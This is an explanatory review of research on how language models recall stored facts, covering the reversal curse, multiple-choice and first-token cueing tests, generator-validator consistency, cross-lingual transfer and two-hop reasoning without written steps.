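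Suppose a model answering the open question gives "Joy Division" a probability of 30 percent, "Oasis" 20 percent, and the Stone Roses, Happy Mondays and the Smiths less than 10 percent each. If it always outputs its most probable answer, it answers "Joy Division". If the options are Oasis, the Stone Roses, Happy Mondays and the Smiths, the same probabilities lead it to choose Oasis, the correct answer, because Joy Division is not an option.

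The options also put the name "Oasis" in the prompt. Geva and colleagues describe recall as a lookup of what the network associates with a name in the prompt. The model can therefore start its lookup from the answer when the question displays it, but not when the question is open.

Multiple-choice scores also include lucky guesses. Under the simplest assumption, a model either knows the answer or picks one of the four options at random. If k is the share of answers it knows, then:

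share correct = k + (1 − k) / 4

A model that gets 80 percent right would know about 73 percent of the answers:

(0.80 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.73

Models usually guess better than chance. If a model can always narrow the options to two, its guesses are right half the time, and the same score of 80 percent means it knows only 60 percent of the answers.

### WikiProfile's multiple-choice questions

Each direct and reverse question in WikiProfile has a multiple-choice version, with three wrong options of the same type and on a similar theme. Calderon and colleagues asked each one eight times and shuffled the options so that the right answer appeared in each position twice. A model passes if it gets more than half right. One that always picks option A gets two out of eight and fails, and one that guesses at random each time has about a 3 percent chance of passing. But a model that guesses one answer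 and repeats it wherever it appears still passes a quarter of the time.

Nearly every model did worse on reverse questions than on forward ones when it had to write its own answer. In multiple choice, nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. The pattern was similar when Calderon and colleagues included facts that the models had not stored, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places. They conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

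The answer options may explain part of the result. In one reverse question, the model must choose which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. The options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model can rule out Friends Again from the wording of the question, so a random guess among the other three is right a third of the time.

Many reverse questions also need an extra detail to make the answer unique. "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" has several answers, so the benchmark adds that Paola Cortellesi directed the film. In multiple choice, a model that knows who directed *There's Still Tomorrow* can pick it without knowing anything about the festival. The detail also helps when the question is open-ended, but the model then has to recall the film's title from the director's name.

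### Recall that starts from names

In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models, with 7 to 13 billion weights each, on facts about the invented people from the experiments by Berglund and colleagues. The training text always put the name first for some people and the description first for others. The models then answered open questions and multiple-choice questions with four options, where the wrong options came from other people in the same group.

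These are the ranges across the six models. The open scores measure the share of the right answer's words that appeared in the response.

| Order in the training text | The question gives | Open answers (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | The name | 92–97 | 65–75 |
| Name, then description | The description | 0–4 | 65–78 |
| Description, then name | The name | 5–11 | 24–28 |
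| Description, then name | The description | 85–94 | 22–31 |

The second row resembles WikiProfile's result. After training on text that put the name first, the models could almost never name the person from the description, but they picked the right name from four options about 70 percent of the time, or about 60 percent after correcting for guessing.

The last row is stranger because producing the answer was easier than recognizing it. After training on "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne", the models could usually produce the name in an open answer, but they did no better than chance when it appeared among four options. Lin and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama 3 70B.

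They propose that the models start recall from names, which would explain both rows. When a multiple-choice question gives the description, the options contain the names, so the model can look up each name and check whether the description it retrieves matches the question. This works if training stored the link from the name to the description, and fails if it stored only the link from the description to the name.

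To look for this habit, Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. The models made a name the subject of that fact in 71 to 100 percent of cases. When the questions were about real celebrities, models without the extra training did so in at least 91 percent of cases. One fine-tuned model wrote that Xavier Pendleton composed *Abyssal Melodies*, then chose Pendleton. It had apparently started from one of the four names and attached the question's description to it.

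Lin and colleagues also estimated how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the chosen option, using the attention weights and how sensitive the model's error was to them. In the middle and later layers of two Llama 2 models, names had much more influence than descriptions. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because they did not test whether changing the flow of information from the names would change the answer.

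The habit was hard to train away. Extending training on the description-first text from 3 to 20 passes left multiple-choice accuracy near chance. Adding multiple-choice questions and answers about another group of invented people improved results for those people but not for the original group.

These results weaken the case that the model stores the link in both directions. When the training text puts the name first, the model can answer a reverse multiple-choice question using only the forward link, from name to description, by checking each option against the description. The open-ended answers showed almost no sign of a separate link from description to name. Berglund and colleagues also found no sign of one in the model's probabilities when they trained GPT-3 on the same kind of facts.

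Multiple-choice accuracy was at chance for the description-first text, even though names and descriptions occurred together as often there as in the name-first text. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the models learned only which name and description occurred together, regardless of order.

Lin and colleagues take success on the name-first facts as evidence that the models understand that the name and description are equivalent. The models do understand this in a sense, because they can use the fact to judge a proposed answer. But that does not mean training stored a way to retrieve the name from the description, which a model needs to answer an open question.

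The WikiProfile evidence cannot settle whether a model recognizes an answer through a stored reverse link or through the forward link. Real facts often appear in both orders on the web, and GPT-5's 74 percent on open reverse questions suggests that it has many reverse links. But for facts that a model recognizes and cannot produce, the forward link is the simpler explanation, and multiple choice cannot rule it out. A better test would check whether the right answer becomes more probable on the open reverse question, even if it is not the model's top answer.

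### Supplying the first token

Sok and colleagues corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors by supplying the first token of the right answer. First-token cueing gives a model less help than four complete options, because the model has to produce the rest of the answer itself. They chose the first token because uncertainty is usually highest there. Across their 16 models, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a more uncertain first token than a randomly chosen right answer in 63 to 83 percent of cases.

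For Llama 3.1 8B, more errors needed only the first token to be corrected than needed two or more. The cue also made some previously correct answers wrong, from 4 percent of them in Llama 3.1 70B to 37 percent in the smallest Gemma. Even when the first token was the whole answer, a model sometimes added to it, for example by turning "Colorado" into "Colorado River".

Random first tokens lowered accuracy by 23 points on average. In two Llama models, the most likely wrong first token lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points, while the right one raised it by 9 to 23 points on the same questions. These controls show that the benefit does not come merely from starting the response for the model. They provide little evidence about whether the model had stored the answer, because a wrong first token makes a right answer almost impossible even if it had.

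The overlap with written reasoning is better evidence. Sok and colleagues let the two Llama models reason before answering, without the cue, and counted an error as repaired if any of 16 attempts was right:

| Model | Share of all errors repaired by reasoning (%) | Share of cue-corrected errors repaired by reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47 | 62 |

The cue and the reasoning therefore tend to correct the same errors. Sok and colleagues take at least one success in 16 attempts as a sign that the model had stored the fact, and they attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues. But Calderon and colleagues' storage test excludes thinking. The criterion is also lenient, since a lucky guess can meet it.

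### Separating recognition from the information in the cue

A cue carries information, so a person told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without having known it. This added information matters most when the right first token was not among the model's own likely candidates, which Sok and colleagues defined as the top tokens that together make up 95 percent of the probability.

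In the two Llama models, the right start was among the model's candidates for about two-fifths of the errors, and the cue corrected about half of these. For the other three-fifths, the right start was not among the candidates, but the cue still corrected 40 to 45 percent. Trying all of the model's own candidates, and counting any success, corrected only 23 to 25 percent.

Sok and colleagues designed a crossed-cue control to test whether the cue works only by narrowing down the answer in these harder cases. They paired questions from the same dataset that had the same type of answer, such as two questions about cities. They matched the pairs so that the model gave the right and wrong first tokens similar probabilities. Each question then received the first token of its own answer in one run and that of its partner's answer in another.

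For example, one question might ask which city hosted the 1900 Olympics (Paris), and the question paired with it might ask which city hosted the 1908 Olympics (London). "P" is right for the first question and wrong for the second, while "L" is wrong for the first and right for the second. If a token has some peculiarity, such as tending to lead to the same name whatever the question, it affects both sides of the comparison.

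If a cue only supplies information, a model asked about 1900 should continue from "L" as confidently as from "P". Sok and colleagues measured confidence by averaging the model's uncertainty over the tokens of the continuation. The four models they tested continued more confidently from the right start on 60 to 67 percent of the questions, compared with 50 percent by chance.

The correction for guessing also applies here. If a model always favors the right start when it recognizes it and is otherwise equally likely to favor either, these results correspond to recognition on a fifth to a third of the questions:

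(0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.20

(0.667 − 0.50) / 0.50 ≈ 0.33

That is evidence of recognition, but only for a minority of the questions. The wrong cue changed the models' original answers in 63 to 89 percent of cases, about as often as the right cue, which changed them in 60 to 83 percent. Whether a model changes its answer therefore reveals little about what it knows, and only the confidence of the continuation differs between the two cues.

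If a model can recognize the correct start of an answer, it might be able to find that start without help. Sok and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B. For each of the 26 letters and ten digits, they took the most probable first token beginning with that character and had the model complete the answer. They then selected the answer to which the model assigned the highest total probability.

The 36 candidates included a right answer for 64 percent of the questions, but selecting among them raised accuracy only from 50 to 52 percent. Beam search, a standard method that develops several partial answers in parallel and keeps the most probable, reached 53 percent. Selecting answers only by the model's confidence in the continuation, ignoring the first token's probability, corrected more errors but replaced so many right answers with wrong ones that accuracy fell to 46 percent.

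The search fails because the right first character must lead to a more confident continuation than the wrong one the model would have chosen. When the model's own answer began with the wrong character, the right character led to a more confident continuation than the median of the other 35 in 83 percent of cases, but it beat the model's own choice in only 40 percent. The crossed-cue control leaves out that choice and compares two first characters to which the model assigns similar probabilities. Multiple choice can have the same effect when the options omit the wrong answer the model would have given.

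In *Inside-Out* (Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), cited by Sok and colleagues, models scored right and wrong answers. For some questions, a model ranked the right answer first but failed to generate it even with extensive sampling. This is possible because an answer can score higher than the alternatives and still have a very low probability of being sampled. An answer with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each attempt has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in 1,000 attempts.

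### When a model rejects its own answer

A model can also produce an answer and then judge it to be wrong. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) report in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* that ChatGPT, in September 2023, correctly answered that 7 + 8 is 15 but responded "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15 was true or false. They call the model a generator when it answers a question and a validator when it judges an answer, and measure how often the two agree.

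A model that accepted every answer would always agree with itself, so the test has to keep such a model from scoring well. For factual questions, Li and colleagues asked the model for one correct and one misleading answer, then gave it both as the options in a two-choice question. They counted the model as consistent if it chose the answer it had offered as correct. Random choices would be consistent 50 percent of the time.

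GPT-4 was consistent on 95 percent of the factual questions, and Alpaca-30B, a much weaker open model, on 80 percent. The often quoted 76 percent for GPT-4 is an average over five tasks, lowered by number puzzles (62 percent) and a task about following conflicting instructions (52 percent). GPT-4 therefore rarely contradicted itself on the factual questions, though a consistent model can still be wrong both times.

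Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca-30B on cases where its answers and judgments agreed. Average consistency rose from 60 to about 93 percent. The model's answers and judgments also became more accurate, although the training data had no labels showing which answers were right. One likely reason is that answers are more often correct when the model's judgments agree with them, so filtering by agreement removes some errors from the training data.

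*RankAlign* (2025) points out that Li and colleagues only ask for judgments on answers the model generated, and that they score agreement as yes or no. It argues for comparing how the generator and the validator rank all the candidate answers. This matters especially for recall failures, because in the original test the validator never judges a right answer that the model cannot produce.

Comparing the rankings raises another problem, because a low probability of generating an answer need not mean that the model would judge it wrong, as Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both right names for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, but the first is much more common. A model asked for an example of a noble gas will say "helium" far more often than "oganesson". A good validator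 should accept both answers in each case, but a generator has to divide its probability among all the right answers.

Rodriguez and colleagues correct for this by also asking the model for a wrong answer. They compare the probabilities of the same answer under the two requests:

corrected score = log p(answer | asked for a right answer) − log p(answer | asked for a wrong answer)

Suppose the model outputs "helium" 40 percent of the time when asked for a noble gas, and 0.4 percent of the time when asked for something that is not a noble gas. For "oganesson", the figures are 0.1 and 0.001 percent. Both answers are 100 times as likely under the first request, so they get the same corrected score, although the model outputs "helium" 400 times as often as "oganesson".

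Rodriguez and colleagues derive this score from a model of a rational agent that never gives an answer it believes is wrong when asked for a right one, or one it believes is right when asked for a wrong one. For such an agent, the odds that the validator gives an answer equal the ratio of the two probabilities times a factor that depends on how readily the agent uses that answer in each case. The correction assumes this factor is close to 1, meaning a common word is equally favored in both cases. Language models do not have such consistent beliefs, and their training rarely involves giving wrong answers on request, so the corrected score is approximate.

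Using it as a training target improved agreement between generation and judgment more than earlier methods did. The tests covered instruction following, coding and knowledge of categories, so they do not show how much it would help with recalling facts about people or events.

An answer can have a low probability because the model gives more probability to another right answer or to another name for the same thing, so part of the gap between producing and recognizing answers is not a failure of recall. WikiProfile largely avoids this problem because its questions have a single right answer and its grader accepts different wordings. When a benchmark question has several right answers but the benchmark lists only one, a model that gives a different right answer may appear to have forgotten the listed one.

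## Changing the wording, language or task of a question

Questions that depend on the same fact can differ in wording, language or task. Models now handle simple rewording well, but they have much more trouble when the question is in another language or when the answer must be inferred from the fact.

### Rewording

Early tests showed that a paraphrase alone could change a model's answer. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) gave fill-in-the-blank models such as BERT several versions of the same statement, and the answer often changed from one version to another.

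Calderon and colleagues found no such sensitivity when they tested models on WikiProfile's source-like and conversational questions. For the band Love and Money, for example, the source-like version mentions "three former members of Friends Again" and the conversational one "three guys from Friends Again". The researchers compared how many facts each of 13 models passed under the two wordings, with and without thinking, on four types of question (direct, reverse and the multiple-choice form of each). None of the 104 comparisons showed a significant difference.

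The newer models are far larger than BERT, and most have been trained to answer questions, whereas BERT learned only to fill in blanks. The rewording in WikiProfile is also mild. Both versions of a question keep the names, and if recall starts from a name in the prompt, replacing "members" with "guys" should matter little. The results don't show which of these explains the difference between the two studies.

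The two studies also measured different things. Elazar and colleagues checked whether a model gave the same answer about the same fact, while Calderon and colleagues compared overall success rates. A model that succeeds on 80 percent of the facts under each wording could be failing on the same facts both times or on entirely different ones. In the second case, the wording would decide the result for 40 percent of the facts. The correction for making 104 comparisons is also strict, requiring a p-value below about 0.0001 for any single difference to count. With 2,150 facts and success rates near 80 percent, the two rates would have to differ by about 5 percentage points to meet that threshold, if the test treats the two wordings as independent samples.

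So the null result rules out a large average effect of conversational wording on clear, short questions. It does not cover nicknames, misspelled names or questions inside a long prompt, and the benchmark's filters had removed facts with ambiguous questions.

### Testing whether a fact crosses languages

Translating a question changes nearly every word, often including the names. But a model that answers correctly in Hindi may have been trained on text that states the fact in Hindi, so a test of whether knowledge transfers between languages must use facts that appear in only one language in the training text.

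In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) approximated this with Wikipedia. They looked for articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, had Gemini write questions about them, and translated the questions into the other 11, with human checks at each stage. One question is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. The answer, Tobias Meister, is well known in Germany and had an article only in German. The benchmark has 384 questions, or 4,608 counting all 12 languages.

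It uses two scores. The overall score is the share of cases in which a model answers correctly both in the source language, where the article exists, and in the language of the test. The transfer score counts only facts that the model got right in the source language. Gemini 2.0 Pro, which had the highest overall score at the time, scored 41.6 percent overall and 65.0 percent on transfer. Dividing one by the other gives its accuracy in the source language:

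41.6 / 65.0 ≈ 0.64

Out of 100 cases, then, the model answered about 42 correctly in both languages and 22 only in the source language, and it failed the other 36 even in the source language. The 22 are recall failures, because the weights clearly hold the fact. The 36 could be missing facts or facts the model cannot recall even in their own language. The much weaker Olmo 2 7B answered only 9 percent of cases correctly in the source language, so most of its errors have little to do with translation.

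Goldman and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasing amounts of help:

| Added to the question | Overall score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.5 |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3 |
| The name of the source language | 41.4 |
| The source language and the article's title in it | 47.4 |
| The relevant text in the source language | 94.3 |

The last row shows that the model can understand the question, read the foreign text and translate the answer. It has trouble retrieving the fact from its weights.

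Wikipedia is an imperfect guide to what a model has read, since a fact without a Hindi article may still appear on a Hindi news site. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) controlled the training text directly by taking a small model trained on English and continuing its training on Persian text with chosen facts removed. In the strictest version, they deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned a fact's subject and tested the model with wrong options close to the right one. A large majority of the facts it had learned in English did not transfer to Persian. Deleting only the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer left enough clues to raise the score. Some apparent transfer in commercial models may therefore be ordinary learning from the second language.

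Models sometimes recall a fact in a local language but not in English. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) separates regional facts that a model misses in both English and the local language from those it gets right in only one. The facts missed in both are concentrated in particular countries, with Ghana and Nigeria among the worst affected. Of the facts that models got right in only one language, the share they got right in the local language was 61 to 73 percent for frontier models and 36 to 61 percent for open-weight models. A fact missed in English may therefore still be in the weights, and an English-only test would wrongly count it as absent.

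### Why the second language does not reach the fact

Much of the difficulty comes from the writing system. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, analyzed five reasoning models on ECLeKTic and a similar benchmark. After controlling for each model's ability to read the language of the question, they found that accuracy was 12 to 13 points higher when that language shared a script with the source language. Being the same language, or from the same family, made no significant further difference. Gemini 2.0 Pro shows the same pattern. It transferred every fact it recalled in German to Indonesian, an unrelated language that also uses the Latin alphabet, but only 23.5 percent of the facts it recalled in Portuguese to Japanese.

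A different script gives a name different tokens, so the lookup starts from different vectors. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested how much this matters by training models from scratch on half English and half Arabic text. They mixed in 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and stated each one 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then fitted a line to the results:

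English accuracy = a + b₁ × (English exposures) + b₂ × (Arabic exposures)

The ratio b₂ / b₁ measures how much one Arabic exposure helps a model answer in English, relative to one English exposure. Averaged over both directions, it was 0.9 percent in a model with 360 million weights, so about 110 exposures to a fact in one language would help as much as one exposure in the language of the question. In a model with 7 billion weights, the ratio was 5.9 percent. Both ratios are very low given that the questions were multiple choice, which usually makes it easier for a model to show that it has stored a fact.

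To isolate the role of tokens, Gaber and colleagues replaced Arabic with a copy of English in which every token had a new number. Grammar and meaning were identical, but transfer was about zero at both model sizes. Transfer rose to 83 percent when each token shared half of its vector with its English counterpart, and to only 9 percent when it shared a fifth. They also replaced each word in the real Arabic data with an English equivalent, keeping the Arabic word order, and transfer rose from 0.9 to 12.6 percent. When they shuffled the dictionary, so that the two languages shared tokens but not their meanings, transfer was 3.0 percent.

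Separate tokens are thus enough to block transfer, but 12.6 percent is still far from full sharing, so other differences between the languages probably matter too. These models trained on only two languages and comparatively little text. Commercial models train on many more languages, and on translations and pages that mix scripts, so they have more chances to connect two versions of a name.

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, offer a rival explanation for such larger models. They found that answers in the second language mostly scatter around the right one. If the name in that language failed to retrieve the fact, wrong answers should be unrelated to the right one. For example, the Indian organization Kreeda Bharti dates from 1992, and Gemini 2.5 Flash confidently gives that year in Hindi. In other languages it gives various years,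 centered close to 1992. The team sampled ten answers per question from five models, including GPT-5, and compared the averages in the two languages. For about 90 percent of the ECLeKTic questions, the averages were as close as those of correct answers. Methods that combine several answers raised transfer by up to 12 points.

This suggests that many facts are weakly available in the second language rather than cut off from it, but the 90 percent figure probably overstates how many. Answers in the two languages can have similar averages even if the most common answer differs, and a model that only guesses that an organization is modern would also produce years scattered around the late twentieth century. The improvement from combining answers is better evidence, because combining guesses would improve accuracy little.

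Writing in another language also recovers facts. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) had six models consider where a fact came from, choose a language, work out the answer in it and translate the answer back. This raised accuracy on ECLeKTic by 15 points over answering directly. Working in English raised it by 9 points, and reasoning in the language of the question raised it by 6, although that used as much compute as letting the model choose. The larger gain must come from the change of language, since reasoning alone did not produce it.

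One reason may be that translation puts the source-language name into the text, and the model can start its lookup from there. Bandarkar and colleagues tested this more directly by writing that name at the start of a model's thinking. Accuracy rose by about 2 points when the two languages used different scripts and by half a point when they shared one. So the name explains some of the script gap, but apparently not most of it.

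### Using a fact before writing it

A question in the same language can also ask for something that follows from a fact, rather than the fact itself. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with models trained on varied biographies of invented people. The models could state nearly everyone's birth date and 98 percent of their majors. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned them on questions about some of the people and tested them on questions about others. In one version, half of the fine-tuning examples stated the relevant fact before the answer.

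Take the question of whether Anya Briar Forger was born in an even month. It needs two steps:

1. Anya Briar Forger was born in October.
2. October is month 10, which is even.

After training on 10,000 people, a model that wrote the month first got the month right for 91.0 percent of new people and the final answer right for 94.2 percent. If it applied the rule perfectly and was right half the time after a wrong month, it would score:

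0.910 + 0.090 × 0.5 = 95.5 percent

So the second step almost never fails once the month is in the text. But when the same model had to answer yes or no immediately, it scored 80.3 percent, where guessing would score 50. Assuming it guessed whenever it didn't complete both steps, it completed them for only about 61 percent of people. The weights held the month and the rule in both tests, so the model failed because it had to use the month without writing it first.

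Other tasks show a much larger gap. For some of them, Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99. These are the results after training on 50,000 people:

| Task | Chance (%) | Fact never written (%) | Written in half of training, absent in test (%) | Written in half of training, written in test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0 | 95.3 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
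| Which of two people has the later birth month? | 54.2 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| What is the major's score? | 1.0 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 99.0 |
| What is the remainder when the score is divided by 5? | 20.0 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 99.3 |
| Which of two majors has the higher score? | 50.5 | 53.9 | 55.0 | 99.6 |
| What is the difference between the two scores? | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 98.4 |

Training with written-out facts barely helps a model that cannot write them out in the test, as comparing the second and third columns of numbers shows. First fine-tuning the model to state each attribute also made little difference.

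The exception is the score itself, which the model usually gives without naming the major. This only requires relabeling, since the model can learn to output 28 wherever it would have output "Communications". The remainder is the same for twenty unrelated majors, and the model does little better than chance on it. A model can therefore sometimes use a fact without writing it out. It can relabel the fact, and it can learn parity from tens of thousands of examples, though parity has only twelve cases.

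A model may be able to state a whole fact but not part of it. For example, it may correctly give a person's full birth date but fail when asked only for the year, because it learned to produce the year after the month and day.

The weakness is specific to facts recalled from the weights. GPT-4 could tell whether two small numbers in the prompt had an even sum without writing the sum first. A two-hop question is like the birth-month question, but its second step uses another stored fact instead of a rule.

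### Larger models

Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the comparisons with a model more than five times as large, trained on 5 million people. They describe its ranking of majors as barely better than guessing even after 2.5 million training examples, but their detailed results show 69.7 percent accuracy. Accuracy stayed near chance only when the model had to give the difference between two scores. More data can therefore teach a model some of these tasks, but the amount needed is far out of proportion to a ranking of 100 items.

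Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 in 2023 on people from Wikipedia whose birth dates it could almost always state. When it had to answer only yes or no, it correctly judged which of two people was born earlier in 71.1 percent of pairs born between 1900 and 1950. For pairs born between 1900 and 1910 it scored 52.3 percent, no better than guessing. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that GPT-4 had seen fewer examples from that decade. A simpler possibility is that it relied on a rough sense of when each person lived, which is enough to order births decades apart but not a few years apart.

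In May 2024, GPT-4 and Llama 3 still failed on individual examples, but these don't show how often the models failed, and both models are now several generations old. Newer models often reason in writing before they answer, which supplies the missing step, so a fair comparison would require turning that reasoning off.

### Finding a person from their attributes

Writing out the steps helps less when the question gives the attributes and asks for the person, a task that Allen-Zhu and Li call inverse search. This is the reversal curse with up to six clues instead of one, which should make the person easier to find. The models scored close to zero even when the question supplied all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Varied biographies, larger models and adding inverse search questions to pretraining did not help. Accuracy improved only when the training text put some attributes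 before the name.

GPT-4 showed a similar imbalance with *Pride and Prejudice*. Given a sentence from the novel, it produced the next one 65.9 percent of the time and the previous one 0.8 percent of the time. It did better with the Bible, where it could write the verse's number, subtract one and recite the verse with that number. This works because verse numbers appear both before and after the verses in online text, so each step follows an order found in the model's training text.

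## How well models answer two-hop questions without written reasoning

A two-hop question chains two stored facts. For example, answering "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" requires knowing that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. The number 86, which links the two facts, is called the bridge entity. A model that writes out its reasoning can write "86" and then answer an ordinary question about element 86, but a model that has to answer immediately must find and use the number inside the network, which researchers call latent reasoning.

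A wrong answer does not show that the model failed to combine the facts, because it may not know how old Tesla was or which element is number 86. The measure that matters is accuracy among the questions for which the model recalls both single facts:

combination rate = (both facts and the two-hop answer right) / (both facts right)

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 two-hop questions correctly. If it recalls both facts for only 50 questions, including the 40 it answers correctly, its combination rate is 80 percent, and 50 of its 60 errors involve a fact it didn't recall. If it recalls both facts for all 100, its combination rate is 40 percent, and all 60 errors are failures to combine the facts.

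### Right answers that skip a hop

A model can also answer a two-hop question correctly without combining two facts, if the first item in the question and the answer appeared together in its training data. For example, in the question of who is married to the performer of "Imagine", the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. Pages about the song often mention Ono, so a model could have learned to link the song directly to her. The same could happen with the street of the club where Oasis played their first gig, if a page about the gig gives the club's address.

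A model may also answer correctly by guessing a common answer. If asked for the birth country of an obscure film's director, it can say "the United States" and often be right. It can also guess from part of a name, such as when an Italian-sounding title suggests Italy.

In 2024, researchers built a set of questions meant to exclude these successes. They left out questions whose first item and answer might have appeared together in training, and removed cases that a model could guess or solve from a partial match. On the remaining questions, the best models combined the facts in 80 percent of cases when the bridge entity was a country, but in only 5 percent when it was a year.

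The overall average therefore depends mostly on the mix of questions. These models would score about 43 percent on a test with equal numbers of country and year questions, and about 73 percent on one with nine country questions for every year question. One possible reason they do better on countries is that training text contains a great deal about each country, so models are trained much more on recalling facts about "France" than about "1987".

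### Two invented facts

Filtering can never be complete, because the training data of large models are too big to search for every trace of a shortcut. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing 693 chains of facts, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a birth city. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They presented each fact in the training data as a question and answer in 30 wordings, and never put both facts of a chain in the same document.

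For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered once immediately and once with the intermediate step written out. For the other 243, the training data included only the single facts, and the two-hop questions were used to test the models.

Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on individual facts. All four models recalled these facts almost perfectly, and they did well on new two-hop questions when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, all four performed at chance.

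The single-fact scores rule out missing facts as the cause, and the success with written reasoning rules out confusion about the question or the odd names. Lack of practice is also unlikely, since the models had trained on immediate answers for 450 other chains. Llama and Qwen, the two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, gave the right city about the same probability as a city taken from another test question, so they were not close to answering correctly.

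Balesni and colleagues then made the task easier for Llama 3 8B in two ways. They first put both facts of a chain in the same training document, and the model could then answer some two-hop questions immediately. This is weak evidence that the model combined the two facts, because the shared document recreates the first shortcut. Balesni and colleagues suggest that when "Russ" and "Showing" occur in the same text, the model may learn to go directly from one to the other.

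The second experiment skipped the fine-tuning and put the two facts in the prompt, mixed with the facts of ten other chains. Llama again answered some of the questions correctly. This time it had not been trained on the chain, so the result counts against the idea that it can't combine two facts without written reasoning. However, the prompt listed all the candidate cities, which made lucky guesses more likely.

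### One invented fact and one real one

The failure with two invented facts might occur only with facts learned in fine-tuning. Balesni and colleagues tested this with two-hop questions in which only the first fact was invented. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, and relied on it already knowing who created Scala. They did this with 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each, such as people's favorite programming languages and countries of birth, and asked 63 types of two-hop question.

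The model recalled more than 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the real ones, and it answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions immediately. If the right answers all came from questions where it recalled both facts, the combination rate was about 31 percent:

0.20 / 0.65 ≈ 0.31

This figure is rough because it divides one average by another. But no text from before the fine-tuning could have linked Hassan-Virtanen to Scala's creator, which rules out the first shortcut. Common guesses don't explain the result either, because the right answers were clearly more probable than random answers from the same test. The result is the study's best evidence that a language model can combine two separately learned facts without writing anything down.

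The researchers tested only chains in which the invented fact comes first, so the study does not show whether a model can also go from a real fact to an invented one. The number of training passes, the learning rate and the use of paraphrases did not explain the difference between the mixed chains and the fully invented ones, and the researchers offered no other explanation. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) traces the failure to the form in which fine-tuning stores a new fact.

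The first version of the paper, from November 2024, was titled *The Two-Hop Curse*, by analogy with the reversal curse. The revised paper drops "curse" from its title and warns in its conclusion that tests on real facts can overstate a model's ability to combine facts, because the model may have used a shortcut, and that tests on invented facts can understate it.

### Real facts in January 2026

A test from January 2026 used real facts again, with questions designed to make shortcuts difficult. In most of them, the first hop leads to a number, such as an age at death, an atomic number or a count of seats in a legislature. The second hop uses that number to identify an element, a US state by the order in which it joined the Union, or the winner of an award in a particular year. A third hop can ask for the state's motto or the winner's year of birth.

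The facts in a chain are mostly unrelated, so they are unlikely to appear on the same page. Always giving the most common answer would score less than 5 percent, and the same limit applies to guessing the intermediate steps. The test also avoids descriptions that work almost like names. For example, "the 17th US president" is such a common description of Andrew Johnson that asking when the 17th US president was born is practically a one-hop question.

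Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7 percent of the single questions correctly, and 96.8 percent of the combined ones when it could reason in writing. It knew nearly all the facts, so its accuracy on the test is nearly the same as its combination rate. There is no such check for the two models below, so their combination rates could be somewhat higher than their scores.

| Model | Two hops (%) | Two hops with filler (%) | Three hops (%) | Three hops with filler (%) |
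|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

The filler was a count from 1 to 300, placed after the question. It contains nothing about the question and no intermediate answers, so it is not written reasoning. But the network processes every token, so each extra one gives it another position at which to work on the problem before answering. Repeating the question several times worked about as well. A model that fails a two-hop question in the ordinary format can therefore still be able to combine the facts, just as a model can fail a single question about something it has stored.

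GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 9.7 percent on two-hop questions and 3.9 percent on three-hop questions. Newer models have not always scored higher, and Opus 4 did better than the later Opus 4.5. Scores also depend on which facts the questions use. With better-known facts, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31 to 52 percent, although Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60 to 53 percent.

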